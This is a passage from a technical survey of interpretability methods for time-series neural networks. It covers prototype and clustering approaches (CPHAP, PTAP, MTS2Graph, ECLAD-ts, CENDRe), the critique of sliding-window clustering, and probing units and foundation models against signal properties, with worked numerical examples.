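Pooling windows by layer can also misrepresent individual units. A group's mean includes windows from every unit that contributed to it, so the shape drawn for one unit may come mostly from others. It is safer to use the groups only to sort the windows, and to average each unit's own windows within a group.

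To connect units with classes, Cho and colleagues make two tables of counts. $F_{UP}$ records how often each unit's windows fall into each group, and $F_{PC}$ how often each group occurs in each class. Multiplying them gives a score for every unit and class:

$$F_{UC} = F_{UP}\,F_{PC}$$

In the second layer of the gesture network, unit 10 scored highly for class 6, and the group of windows that mostly activated it had a W shape. Unit 19 was associated with class 4 and a convex curve, and unit 27 with class 1 and an inverted concave curve. In the phone-sensor network, several units each had high scores for two classes.

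The product can link a unit to a class in which it was never active. Suppose a group has 100 windows from unit A, all from class 1, and 100 from unit B, all from class 2. The group occurs equally often in both classes, so unit A gets a score of 100 × 100 = 10,000 for each. Counting only unit A's windows gives 100 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. This direct count needs no additional labels and better measures when a unit is active. Neither number measures whether the unit affects the network's answer.

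### PTAP

A year later, the same group (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the averages with real examples in *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes*. They call these examples prototypes of temporally activated patterns, or PTAPs. Each prototype is a window from the data, so averaging cannot distort it.

The method chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole collection of exciting windows. It measures the resemblance by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of data based on a similarity function, or kernel, $k$. For $n$ windows $x_i$ and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, the discrepancy is smallest when

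$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p \in S} k(x_i,p) \;-\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{p,q \in S} k(p,q)$$

is largest. The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to many windows, and the second penalises prototypes that are similar to each other. Testing every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm is greedy: it adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises $J$ most.

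Suppose there are six windows of shape A and three of shape B, with similarity 1 between windows of the same shape and 0 otherwise. The first choice is an A, which gives $J$ = 1/3, while a B would give −1/3. The second is a B, which raises $J$ to 1/2, while another A would leave it at 1/3. The third is an A, because two As and one B match the 2:1 ratio in the data. Two similar prototypes can therefore mean that a shape is common, but near-duplicate windows can also make a shape look more common than it is.

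The main change from earlier prototype selection is the kernel. A common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel on the raw values:

$$k(x,y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$$

The RBF kernel compares windows step by step, so it handles shifts badly. The windows 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart. Their squared distance is 18, while each has a squared distance of 9 from a flat line at zero. The kernel therefore gives each window a higher similarity to the flat line than to the other window. On the gesture data, the RBF kernel produced two groups, 2 and 7, with the same shape at different offsets.

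PTAP instead compares the network's responses to the windows. In *Understanding Learned Representations in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang (2024) explains that PTAP represents each window by the feature vector at its time point, which contains the values of the layer's units. The similarities come from a Gram matrix, which normally contains the inner product of every pair of vectors, so two windows are similar if they produce large values in the same units.

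This merges shifted copies partly because of pooling. For both spike windows, the filter −1, 2, −1 produces a single 6 and zeros elsewhere. A pooling layer that keeps the maximum over the window turns both results into 6, so later layers receive identical input. In a network without pooling or large strides, the feature vectors change more as a pattern moves, so this benefit may be smaller.

A plain inner product kernel also has the drawback that maximum mean discrepancy then compares only the average feature vector of the prototypes with that of all the windows. If half the windows had a feature value of 0 and half a value of 2, a single prototype with the value 1 would match perfectly, although it resembles neither half. An RBF kernel on the feature vectors would avoid this while keeping most of the tolerance to shifts.

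PTAP also has value-attribution plots, which are meant to show which part of a window matters. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a node's value among the input steps that produced it. Each point shows the input value and LRP score of one time step. Most plots curve upwards, with higher scores for values far from the mean. One window in group 22 had a narrower and taller middle section than the group's prototype, followed by a steep drop that caused a slight dip in its plot.

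The upward curve comes partly from how LRP scores are calculated. In a ReLU network, the LRP score of an input value amounts to the value multiplied by the gradient, as the earlier CPHAP paper explains. Even a moving average with weights of 1/3 gives each value $x$ a score of $x/3$, so the scores rise in a straight line with the values. In a series with a mean of zero, large values get large scores whether or not the unit is especially sensitive to peaks. Departures from the usual curve, such as the dip at the steep drop, are more informative.

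### Series with several signals

Many recordings contain several signals, such as the three axes of an accelerometer, and a unit may respond to one signal or to a combination. MultiVISION, a 2022 method by Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi, extends CPHAP to this case. It runs each recording through the network several times, each time keeping some signals and setting the others to zero, and collects the windows that excite each unit. If a unit responds when only signals 1 and 3 remain, those two are enough to excite it.

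With $d$ signals there are $2^d - 1$ combinations to try, which is 3 for a two-lead heart trace, 511 for the nine signals in the phone-sensor data and 131,071 for 17 sensors. Setting a signal to zero can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so some of the responses may never occur with real recordings.

Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi (2023), in *MTS2Graph*, add the order in which the patterns occur. The method works as follows.

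1. Collect the exciting windows for all combinations of signals, with the 5 per cent threshold of CPHAP.
2. Cluster each layer's windows with k-shape and keep one representative per cluster.
3. Draw a graph for each layer, with a point for each cluster and an arrow from one cluster to the next whenever their patterns follow each other in a recording. Repeated transitions make the arrow heavier.
4. Join the layers' graphs by connecting each pattern to the patterns of the layer below from which it is built.
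5. Turn each point of the graph into a vector, add up the vectors in each segment of a recording, and train a new classifier on the result.

The order of patterns can matter even when two recordings share a pattern. In one gesture recording, the first-layer patterns were 29, 25 and 10, and in a recording from another class they were 24, 31 and 25. Pattern 25 comes in the middle of the first sequence and at the end of the second, a difference that a count of patterns would not show.

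Younis and colleagues tested MTS2Graph on ten datasets, including gestures, spoken digits, sign language and heart traces. It had the highest accuracy on two and tied for the highest on two more. Its average rank among the classifiers was 3.5, ahead of a fully convolutional network at 4.0. On the two-lead heart traces, it reached an accuracy of 0.90 with both leads together and 0.78 when it treated them as separate series.

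High accuracy shows that the sequence of patterns carries information about the class, but the predictions come from the new classifier, not from the network whose units supplied the patterns. Patterns unrelated to those units might also classify gestures well. Running the same procedure on windows cut at random would show how much the units contribute.

### Why clustering every window fails

Keogh and Lin object to clustering sliding windows, which are cut from a long series starting at step 1, then step 2 and so on. They found that k-means could return very different centres on repeated runs with the same data. *MDL-based time series clustering* (Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues, 2012) describes the typical result as sine waves that are essentially independent of the input.

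The problem begins with the average of all windows. Take the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and cut it into windows of three steps:

| Window | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Output of −1, 2, −1 after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

The spike passes through every position, so the average is flat. The same holds for any long series, apart from small effects at the ends, because each value appears once at each position. Each k-means centre is the average of its group, so the centres, weighted by group size, must average to this flat line. If one centre has a peak in the middle, the others must together have a matching dip there, even though real patterns need not cancel out in this way.

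The windows also have no natural groups. Moving a window by one step usually changes it very little, so a heartbeat produces a long chain of gradually changing windows. K-means has to cut the chain somewhere, and many cuts are about equally good. Each centre then averages the heartbeat over a range of offsets, which removes sharp details and leaves slow waves. *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering* (Idé, 2006) derives the sine waves under fairly general conditions.

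*On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (Alexeev, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeats an experiment by Keogh and Lin with three artificial shapes: a plateau called the cylinder, a rising ramp called the bell and a falling ramp called the funnel. There were 30 series, each 128 steps long. Clustering the whole series gave three sensible centres. Joining the series end to end and clustering every 128-step window gave three centres that were near-perfect sine waves.

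The joined series repeats roughly every 128 steps, which is also the window length. Each window is therefore a noisy, rotated copy of the others, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. Rotating all the centres by the same amount gives an equally good solution, so the data don't determine which one k-means returns.

The way clustering fails depends on the window length. Alexeev and colleagues took the logarithm of Apple's share price on 10,590 trading days and clustered all windows of 100 days into ten groups. Every centre was almost a flat line. Prices change little in 100 days compared with 42 years, so the groups separated high prices from low ones instead of separating different shapes of price movement. For a random walk of length $m$ and windows of length $w$, their bound on the relative unevenness of the centres is of the order of $w^3/m$. In a series this long, the bound guarantees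 flat centres only for windows much shorter than about 22 days, so it does not cover the almost flat centres they found with 100-day windows.

When the windows are long compared with the series, the groups are often just consecutive stretches of time. In a random walk whose steps have unit variance, the expected squared distance between windows starting at $s$ and $s'$ is

$$E\lVert x_s - x_{s'} \rVert^2 = w\,|s-s'|$$

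The expected distance between two windows depends only on how far apart they start. A walk of 100 steps has 30 windows of length 71, and the best way to divide them into three groups by expected distance is to put the first ten in one group, the next ten in another and the last ten in the third. One can predict this grouping without seeing the data.

### Attempts to rescue it

Several researchers replied that clustering could still work if windows were compared differently. Chen (2005) blamed Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between windows, and proposed an alternative.

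Simon, Lee and Verleysen (2006), in *Unfolding preprocessing for meaningful time series clustering*, tested the self-organising map, the algorithm that CPHAP uses. For two sets of model windows $P$ and $Q$ from separate runs, they added up the distance from each window in $P$ to the closest one in $Q$:

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_{i} \min_{j} \lVert p_i - q_j \rVert$$

If clustering captures something about a series, the results of two runs on the same series should be closer than the results of runs on two different series. With ordinary windows of three values, sunspot counts and a random walk could hardly be distinguished on the map, because successive values were so similar that nearly all windows lay close to the line where all three values are equal.

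Simon and colleagues then put a gap between the values in each window, such as 40 months for the sunspots. This made the values less similar, and the map separated the series clearly. Series that changed quickly from step to step needed no gap. But a convolutional unit with stride 1 takes in every step of its window, and leaving out 39 of every 40 values would remove most of what it responds to.

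Telling two datasets apart is also easier than recovering the shapes in them. Chen (2007), in *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering*, found that gaps leave the centres too smooth, and proposed restricting the clustering to the region the windows occupy. With this restriction, the centres kept the character of the original series on 12 datasets.

Rakthanmanon and colleagues were not convinced by Chen's fixes. One fix had produced two groups from a heart trace that contained only one kind of beat. A cardiologist noticed that one of the group centres had a slope that did not exist in the data. The trace was about 5.2 beats long, and the method had averaged the incomplete beat into the others because it had to assign every part of the trace to a group.

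They therefore argue that clustering must leave some data out to be sound. In sign language, for example, the hands also move between signs, and these movements can last longer than the signs themselves. Another example is a sentence containing three versions of the name David and three of Peter. When the spaces are removed and the text is cut into every run of five letters, ordinary clustering finds the group "david", "dovid" and "davud", but also meaningless groups such as "nofpe", "nedpe" and "andpe". This happens even though the names make up 40 per cent of the text, a larger share than meaningful patterns make up in most recordings.

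Their own method groups windows only if this shortens the description of the data. Let $DL(B)$ be the number of bits needed to store window $B$, and $DL(B \mid H)$ the number needed to store its difference from a typical shape $H$. A necessary condition for putting them together is

$$DL(B) > DL(B \mid H)$$

In one example, a slightly noisy straight line of 250 values takes about 1,822 bits to store directly, but only 643.5 bits as a line plus small differences, including 16 bits for the line. At each step, the algorithm starts a new group, extends an existing one or merges two, choosing whichever saves the most bits. It stops when none of these saves any. On the heart trace, it found one group of five complete beats and left out 12.5 per cent of the data. In a noisy recording from a wire-winding machine, it left out about 26 per cent.

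### What selection by activation changes

Choosing windows by activation also leaves out data, in principle 95 per cent of it for each unit. In the table above, a threshold of 4 selects only the window with the spike in the middle. The average of the selected windows no longer has to be flat, and the unit's activation has already aligned them. Keogh and Lin's objection therefore mostly does not apply to a unit with a brief, sharp response.

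Pooling the windows of a whole layer undoes much of this. Suppose a layer has 64 units, each active at its own random 5 per cent of positions. The share of positions selected by at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

Real units overlap, so the actual share is smaller. But one unit may respond as a heartbeat begins to rise, another at its peak and a third as it falls. Their windows would then contain the same beat at many offsets, much like windows taken by sliding along the series. CPHAP clusters these windows together, so the problem is more likely to affect its groups than groups made from one unit at a time.

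Near-duplicate windows from a single unit cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the second layer of the gesture network, five active nodes in a row give five copies of the same event, spread over 32 steps. Averaging these copies blurs any feature shorter than 32 steps. Using prototypes avoids the blurring, but the event is still counted five times when the algorithm measures how common each shape is.

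The level of the series can also dominate the grouping, as it did with Apple's share price. The filter −1, 0, 1 gives the same output for the rises 0, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7. The squared distance between these rises is 75, while the squared distance from 0, 1, 2 to the flat line 1, 1, 1 is only 2. A map that compares raw values would put the first rise with the flat line and the second somewhere else. Several groups for one unit may show the same rise at different heights, which would make a simple unit seem to respond to several shapes.

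In deep layers, groups may reflect timing more than shape. Windows in the gesture network's third convolution cover 542 of the 945 steps. If most people begin the gesture at about the same moment, windows with similar starting times will look alike. Listing the starting times in each group would show whether the windows were grouped by timing.

The comparison by Simon and colleagues can serve as a direct test. We can cluster one unit's windows several times with different random starts, then do the same with an equal number of windows cut at random from the same recordings. If the unit's cluster centres from different runs are no closer to each other than to the centres from the random windows, we learn little about the unit from the groups.

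### Removing duplicates, aligning windows and choosing the number of groups

Duplicate windows should be removed before clustering. Keeping only the strongest node in each unbroken run removes most of them, but a brief dip below the threshold splits one event into two runs. Requiring a minimum distance between selected nodes avoids selecting the same event twice. Half a window, or about 51 steps in the second layer of the gesture network, is a reasonable starting distance. Events that repeat faster than this need a shorter one.

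The selected windows are already roughly aligned, because each is centred on a node with high activation. If the average still looks blurred, one can slide each window a few steps to match the group's centroid, as k-shape does. When Rakthanmanon and colleagues merge two groups of different lengths, they try every offset and keep the one that saves the most bits. The shifts for a unit's windows should stay small, because alignment can create patterns. For example, aligning windows of pure noise by their highest values produces an average with a spike in the middle. Applying the same alignment to randomly cut windows shows how much of a shape comes from the procedure.

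Normalising each window before clustering makes shapes easier to compare, but it removes the window's mean and amplitude, and the unit may respond to either. Plotting the unit's activation against the mean and amplitude of the original windows in each group shows whether it does.

No formula gives the right number of groups. Cho and colleagues used 64 for every layer, while Younis and colleagues chose 38, 28 and 18 for three layers of their heart-trace network by trial and error. For new data, they suggest the elbow method, which adds groups until another one barely reduces the distances within groups. Choosing groups by how many bits they save is stricter, because it can also leave some windows ungrouped.

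A more direct check is to split the recordings in half, by person where possible, and cluster each half separately. Shapes that appear in only one half are poor evidence about the unit. For each shape that appears in both, a plot should show the mean, a real window close to it and several random windows from the group, so that readers can easily see if averaging has turned a W into a U.

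## Grouping the network's activations instead of the input windows

ECLAD-ts, a 2025 method by Holzapfel and colleagues, needs no windows, so it avoids the problem of windows that are as long as the series. It describes each time step by the activations of many units at that step, and groups time steps with similar activations. Holzapfel and colleagues call each group a concept, even before anyone has recognised or named what it contains.

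### From activation maps to masks

*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) introduced the procedure for image networks, where it groups pixels. The procedure combines activations from several layers because early layers encode simple details and later layers encode more abstract patterns. For time series, it works as follows.

1. Choose layers at regular intervals through the network. In ResNet18, a network with four stages, Holzapfel and colleagues took one layer from each stage.
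2. Run a series $x$ through the network and stretch each activation map to the length of the input. Linear interpolation fills the gaps between nodes with evenly spaced values.
3. Stack the stretched maps, so that each time step $t$ has a vector $d_x(t)$ with one entry per unit.
4. Group the vectors from all series with mini-batch k-means, a version of k-means that works through the data in small batches. Each group $c$ has a centre, or centroid, $\gamma_c$.

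A group's mask marks the time steps whose vectors are closer to its centroid than to any other:

$$m_c(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\min_q \lVert d_x(t) - \gamma_q \rVert = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a small example, a network with two units processes a series of five steps. Unit A is the spike filter −1, 2, −1 with ReLU. Unit B, in a deeper layer, has only three nodes. Interpolation stretches their values from 0, 4, 0 to 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. K-means with two groups gives the centroids (0, 1) and (6, 4).

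| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B, stretched | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance to (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to (6, 4) | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Mask of the second group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mask contains only the spike, mainly because unit A has the larger values. If we divide unit A's values by 6, the best two groups become steps 2 to 4 in one and steps 1 and 5 in the other, so the mask is three times as wide. A ReLU network makes the same predictions after this change if unit A's outgoing weights are multiplied by 6, so the masks depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation would remove this dependence, but the published procedure does not include it.

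ECLAD-ts has no activation threshold and puts every time step into a group, including background. This resembles clustering all windows, which Keogh and Lin rejected. Their objection would apply in full if a layer had one filter for each position in a window and each filter copied the value there, because the activation vectors would then be the windows themselves. Trained filters respond to patterns instead of copying values, so the objection is weaker. ECLAD-ts also shows masks over real series instead of averaged shapes.

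### The importance score

To measure whether a group matters for the prediction, ECLAD-ts uses the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. A function $g$ summarises how far apart they are:

$$g(y) = \lVert y\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}y^\top \rVert_2$$

Here $y$ is the vector of logits and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, so the matrix inside the norm contains the difference between every pair of logits. With two classes, $g$ is proportional to the gap between them. The method then adds up the gradients of $g$ with respect to the input values over the group's mask:

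$$r_c(x) = \sum_t m_c(t)\,\frac{\partial g(f(x))}{\partial x_t}, \qquad I_c = \frac{\bar r_c}{\max_q |\bar r_q|}$$

where $f$ is the network and $\bar r_c$ is the average of $r_c(x)$ over all series that contain the group. The importance score $I_c$ lies between −1 and 1. If the series has several signals, each signal gets its own score.

Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced the function $g$ in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* to get a score that needs one evaluation per image instead of one for every combination of concept and class. They added up the absolute values of the gradients, so their scores could not be negative. Holzapfel and colleagues keep the sign. In their reading, a group with a score near 1 helps the network tell the classes apart, while a group with a score near −1 brings the logits closer together and makes the network less sure. A score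 near 0 means the group is unimportant.

This reading can be wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of raising the input values, not the effect of the pattern being present. Suppose a network recognises a class by a dip, using the filter 1, −2, 1, so a deeper dip increases its confidence. Raising the value at the bottom makes the dip shallower, so the gradient there is −2 and a mask on that step gives a negative score. The score would wrongly suggest that the dip lowers the network's confidence.

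Keeping the sign also lets gradients cancel. If the gap between the logits equals the output of the spike filter, the gradients around a spike are −1, 2 and −1. A mask on the peak alone gives 2, but a mask on the whole spike gives 0, where the older score would give 4. Gradients cancel in the same way for any filter that ignores the level of the series, since its weights add up to zero. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a group is unimportant. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) present a successor to ECLAD-ts with a related score for each class. They say that the sign is meaningful only when different classes have opposite signs.

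### Planted patterns

To have something to compare the masks with, Holzapfel and colleagues made three artificial datasets with patterns at known positions.

| Dataset | Planted patterns | Background |
|---|---|---|
| syntheticL2 | One pattern in class 0, none in class 1 | Square wave and noise |
| syntheticL4 | Upward bump in class 0, downward bump in class 1 | Sine wave and noise |
| syntheticLm | A pattern in the first signal for class 0, in the second for class 1, none for class 2 | Sine wave in one signal, a random polynomial in the other, noise in both |

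In syntheticL2, an uninterrupted background counts as a second pattern, because a network can use it to recognise class 1. Holzapfel and colleagues trained InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 on each dataset with ten random seeds. All the networks classified the validation data perfectly.

Two scores from the original ECLAD work measure how well the extracted groups fit the planted patterns. One of them, representation correctness, adds up the distances from each step in the pattern's mask to the nearest step in the group's mask, and from each step in the group's mask to the nearest step in the pattern's mask. If a pattern covers steps 3 to 5 and a group's mask covers steps 4 to 6, the total is 2. IoU is zero for every mask that doesn't overlap the pattern, whether it misses by one step or by a hundred. The distance increases with the size of the miss, which is useful because a network's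 activations may be strongest just beside a pattern.

A group is aligned if the pattern closest to it is an important one and the average distance is below a threshold, here 20 per cent of the largest possible distance. Representation correctness is the average distance of the aligned groups with a minus sign, so a perfect score is 0. Importance correctness compares the aligned groups $A$ with the unaligned groups $U$:

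$$IC = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{c \in A}|I_c| - \operatorname{mean}_{c \in U}|I_c|}{\max_c |I_c|}$$

It is close to 1 if the aligned groups have high importance and the others have almost none.

Holzapfel and colleagues compared ECLAD-ts with three other methods. The first was ECLAD itself, applied to time series with its older importance score. The second, ConceptShap, inserts a small layer that projects the activations onto a few directions, and scores each direction by its average contribution to accuracy. The third was MultiVISION, which they ran on one deep layer of each network.

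On syntheticL2, ECLAD and ECLAD-ts located the patterns about equally well, as expected, because they form the same groups. MultiVISION found only background. ConceptShap did well with InceptionTime but not with the other networks. It did well there because its masks covered whole series of one class, and such masks perfectly match an uninterrupted background. Its importance scores also did not converge in several runs. The scores measure how much accuracy falls when one concept is missing, and accuracy does not fall when the missing concept is redundant.

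On syntheticL4, neither ConceptShap nor MultiVISION produced any aligned groups. On syntheticLm, only ECLAD-ts produced any. ECLAD found the right times there but could not identify which signal contained the pattern. The advantage of ECLAD-ts comes from making a separate copy of each mask for every signal, not from better groups. One of the copies can then match a pattern that occurs in only one signal. ECLAD-ts had the highest average importance correctness on all three datasets.

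The groups also showed how some of the networks solved the task. For one ResNet18 trained on syntheticL2, the most important group was the background, while the groups on the planted pattern had lower scores. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the network mostly detected whether anything interrupted the background.

### Why a planted pattern is only a proxy

A network can reach perfect accuracy without using every planted pattern, so accuracy can't show which patterns it uses. In syntheticL4, it can detect only the upward bump and assign every series without one to class 1. In general, if there are $N$ classes with one pattern each, a network needs to detect only $N-1$ of the patterns.

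This can lower the score of a method that describes the network correctly. Suppose a network depends on the upward bump and ignores the downward one. A correct method gives the upward bump an importance of 1, and gives the downward bump and the background 0. The importance correctness is then 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, half of the maximum, even though every importance is right. Conversely, a method could score well by marking patterns that are obvious in the data but irrelevant to the network.

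A network may also use only part of a pattern. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel and colleagues planted squares, triangles and half-circles in the series, and the method's masks were strongest at the corners of the squares, where the series differs most from the background. A mask covering the full square would match the planted position better but show less accurately what the network uses. They also limited their tests with planted frequencies to a single signal, since a network given two signals would probably learn local shapes instead of the frequencies.

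### A second test

*CENDRe* also compares the methods using new scores on nine datasets, with planted patterns 40 steps long in series of 400 steps. The representation score is the share of a mask's weight that falls inside the planted pattern, using the best group for each pattern. The importance score is the average of each group's best share, weighted by the group's importance. The table gives averages over three types of network and 11 random seeds.

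| Method | Representation | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |
| CENDRe, default version | 0.651 | 0.792 |

ECLAD-ts again located the patterns best, on all nine datasets, but the earlier result for importance did not hold up, as its importance score was lower than MultiVISION's.

The new importance score also has problems. The published formula adds the importances with their signs and divides by the sum of their absolute values, so a well-placed group with a negative importance lowers the score. This can happen with ECLAD-ts but not with CENDRe, where importances cannot be negative. The benchmark also counts the absence of a shape as a pattern. A single shape covers a tenth of the series, so even a random mask has about 90 per cent of its weight on the part without the shape. This may be why MultiVISION scores 0.722 even though its masks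 follow none of the shapes.

CENDRe also locates groups differently. ECLAD-ts can form groups in a network with any receptive field, but when it stretches a map, it puts each node's value at the centre of the node's window. In the ten-block InceptionTime, the event that caused the value may be up to 171 steps from that centre. CENDRe instead computes how much each input value affects the activations' similarity to the group's own centroids, relative to those of other groups. The mask then covers the input steps that place the activations in that group.

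The same calculation works after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves. When a network had learned to tell two frequency bands apart, the masks over time had no visible pattern, but the masks over frequency were concentrated in particular bands.

The methods also choose the number of groups differently. For ECLAD-ts, Holzapfel and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups and chose by eye which results to show. CENDRe starts with 50 small groups and merges them, keeping the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. On four datasets, the number of small groups explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the representation score, and the random seed explained about 70 per cent. Repeating the analysis on several trained networks is therefore more useful than tuning the number of groups.

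### Real recordings

In *Concept Extraction for Time Series With ECLAD* (2024), Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe had already tried an early version on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements. Actors either draw a replica gun, aim it and put it back, or make the same movement with a pointed finger. Earlier research had identified two details that distinguish the movements: an extra lift of the hand when there is a gun, and an overshoot as the hand comes down when there is none. In the 2025 study, Holzapfel and colleagues found both details among the important groups of an InceptionTime network with 96.6 per cent accuracy. ConceptShap and MultiVISION gave broad masks that singled out neither detail.

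ECLAD-ts was also applied to a network that detects faulty runs of a sheet-metal press from force measurements. Experts look at the slopes before a hollow in the middle of the curve, and ECLAD-ts rated one type of slope as very important. In one misclassified run, the slope fell into the group typical of the other class, which may explain the error. The researchers got both results by inspecting plots, and they already knew which parts of the series to look for.

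### Reading one unit from a centroid

The groups describe combinations of units, so a mask on the overshoot does not show which individual units respond to that overshoot. Each vector has 960 entries if the ResNet18 has the usual 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in its four stages.

The centroid contains some of this information, because each coordinate is one unit's average activation in the group. The raw numbers are hard to compare, since a unit may be high everywhere. It is better to subtract the unit's overall mean $\mu_k$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

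$$z_{c,k} = \frac{\gamma_{c,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the small example, unit A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so its coordinate of 6 in the spike group gives $z$ = 2. For unit B, $z$ = 1.6. Both units are unusually active at the spike, unit A slightly more so. To study one unit, we can compare its $z$ values across all groups and then check what share of its most active time steps falls within the highest-scoring group. If the share is small, the group's mask describes the unit poorly.

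A pattern that only one unit detects may not get its own group. With 960 unrelated units on a common scale, the expected squared distance between two activation vectors is 1,920, and a rise of three standard deviations in one unit adds 9, less than half a per cent. The other 959 units then determine the group, and the pattern would be found only by looking at the windows that excite that one unit.

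## Matching units to signal properties, synthetic series and recorded quantities

Grouping windows or activations produces typical shapes, but someone still has to recognise them. Another approach is to start with a named quantity, such as slope, period or snow depth, and look for units whose values follow it. This quantity replaces the human-drawn masks used in Network Dissection. It can be calculated from the signal, set by an experimenter who generates the series, or taken from related data produced by another instrument or model.

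### Properties computed from the signal

A program can calculate many properties of a series at every time step without help from an annotator. Examples are the slope, the volatility (how much the values vary within a short stretch) and the power in a frequency band. To compare such a property $s(t)$ with the values $a_k(t)$ of unit $k$, one can compute their correlation:

$$r_k(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s(t)-\bar s\big)\big(a_k(t+\tau)-\bar a_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(s(t)-\bar s\big)^2 \,\sum_t \big(a_k(t+\tau)-\bar a_k\big)^2}}$$

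The bars denote averages, and $\tau$ is the lag, the number of steps by which the unit's response trails the property. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The property should cover the same stretch of input as the unit. For a unit with a receptive field of three steps, the slope of the best-fitting line is $(x_{t+1} - x_{t-1})/2$. The filter −1, 0, 1 computes twice this slope, so its output has a correlation of 1 with it. ReLU then sets the response to every fall to zero. If the slopes in the data are normally distributed around zero, this lowers the correlation to about 0.86, even though the unit detects rises perfectly. Comparing the unit with the upward slope alone, with falls counted as zero, brings the correlation back to 1.

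Lag matters most in networks that use only past values. In these networks, the filter −1, 2, −1 can respond to a spike only after the next value has arrived, so its response is one step late. Suppose a ten-step series has a spike at step 5, and the property is 1 at the spike and 0 elsewhere. The unit's only positive value is at step 6, so the correlation is −0.11 at lag 0 and 1 at lag 1. It is best to choose the lag on some recordings and compute the final correlation on others, because the best of many lags can give a high correlation even for an unrelated unit.

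To match units to frequency bands, the filter output needs to be averaged after ReLU. A filter tuned to a 10 Hz rhythm produces a 10 Hz output, which averages to zero over a full cycle however strong the rhythm is. ReLU keeps only the positive halves, so the average over a full cycle becomes $A/\pi$ for a rhythm of amplitude $A$ and increases with the rhythm's strength.

*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017) applies the method to convolutional networks for EEG. For each frequency band, it averages the squared envelope, which measures the rhythm's power from moment to moment, over the receptive field. It then correlates these averages with each filter's outputs and draws the results as a scalp map. A second map correlates the power with the class labels instead. This map is a useful check because a unit that detects a class for any reason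 will correlate with every property that differs between the classes.

Correlation can miss a unit that responds only to moderate volatility, because its value rises and then falls as volatility increases. The pattern is easier to see if one sorts the time steps by volatility into equal-sized bins and plots the unit's average value in each bin. *TSAE* (2026) does this for sparse features, which are learned combinations of units.

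Several properties may also change together. In windows of zeros with a single spike, the range, the standard deviation and the peak curvature are all proportional to the spike's height. If a dataset contains no other events, a unit that correlates with one of these properties correlates equally with all three. Determining which one the unit responds to requires synthetic series in which they vary separately.

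### Synthetic series with known parameters

An experimenter who generates a series from a formula knows exactly how large its trend is or when a change occurs. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) generated series this way for seven concepts. They ran the series through Chronos and MOMENT, two models pretrained on large collections of time series, without changing the models' weights.

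| Concept | How the series is made | Known parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | $x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ | Dependence $\phi$ on the previous value |
| Level shift | Noise, plus $\Delta$ from step $\tau$ onwards | Size $\Delta$, time $\tau$ |
| Random walk | $x_t = x_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$ | Drift $\mu$ |
| Spectral | A sum of sine waves plus noise | Frequencies, amplitudes |
| Time-warped sinusoid | A sine wave, stretched and squeezed irregularly in time, plus noise | Base frequency, strength of the warp |
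| Trend | $x_t = \beta t + \varepsilon_t$ | Slope $\beta$ |
| Variance shift | Noise whose standard deviation changes at step $\tau$ | Time $\tau$, both standard deviations |

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a time instead of a lag.

To find out which layers contain these parameters, Pandey and colleagues used linear probes. They pooled the hidden states of layer $l$ into a single vector $z^{(l)}$ and fitted a linear formula that predicts the parameter $\theta$ from it:

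$$\hat\theta^{(l)} = W^{(l)} z^{(l)} + b^{(l)}$$

They fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the series and validated them on the other 20 per cent. A low squared error means that a weighted sum can recover the parameter from the layer.

The probes recovered most concepts by the second transformer layer, after which the errors levelled off. The AR(1) coefficient, the trend slope and level shifts were the easiest to recover. Variance shifts became easier in deeper layers, while frequencies and time warps remained hard throughout. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on all seven concepts.

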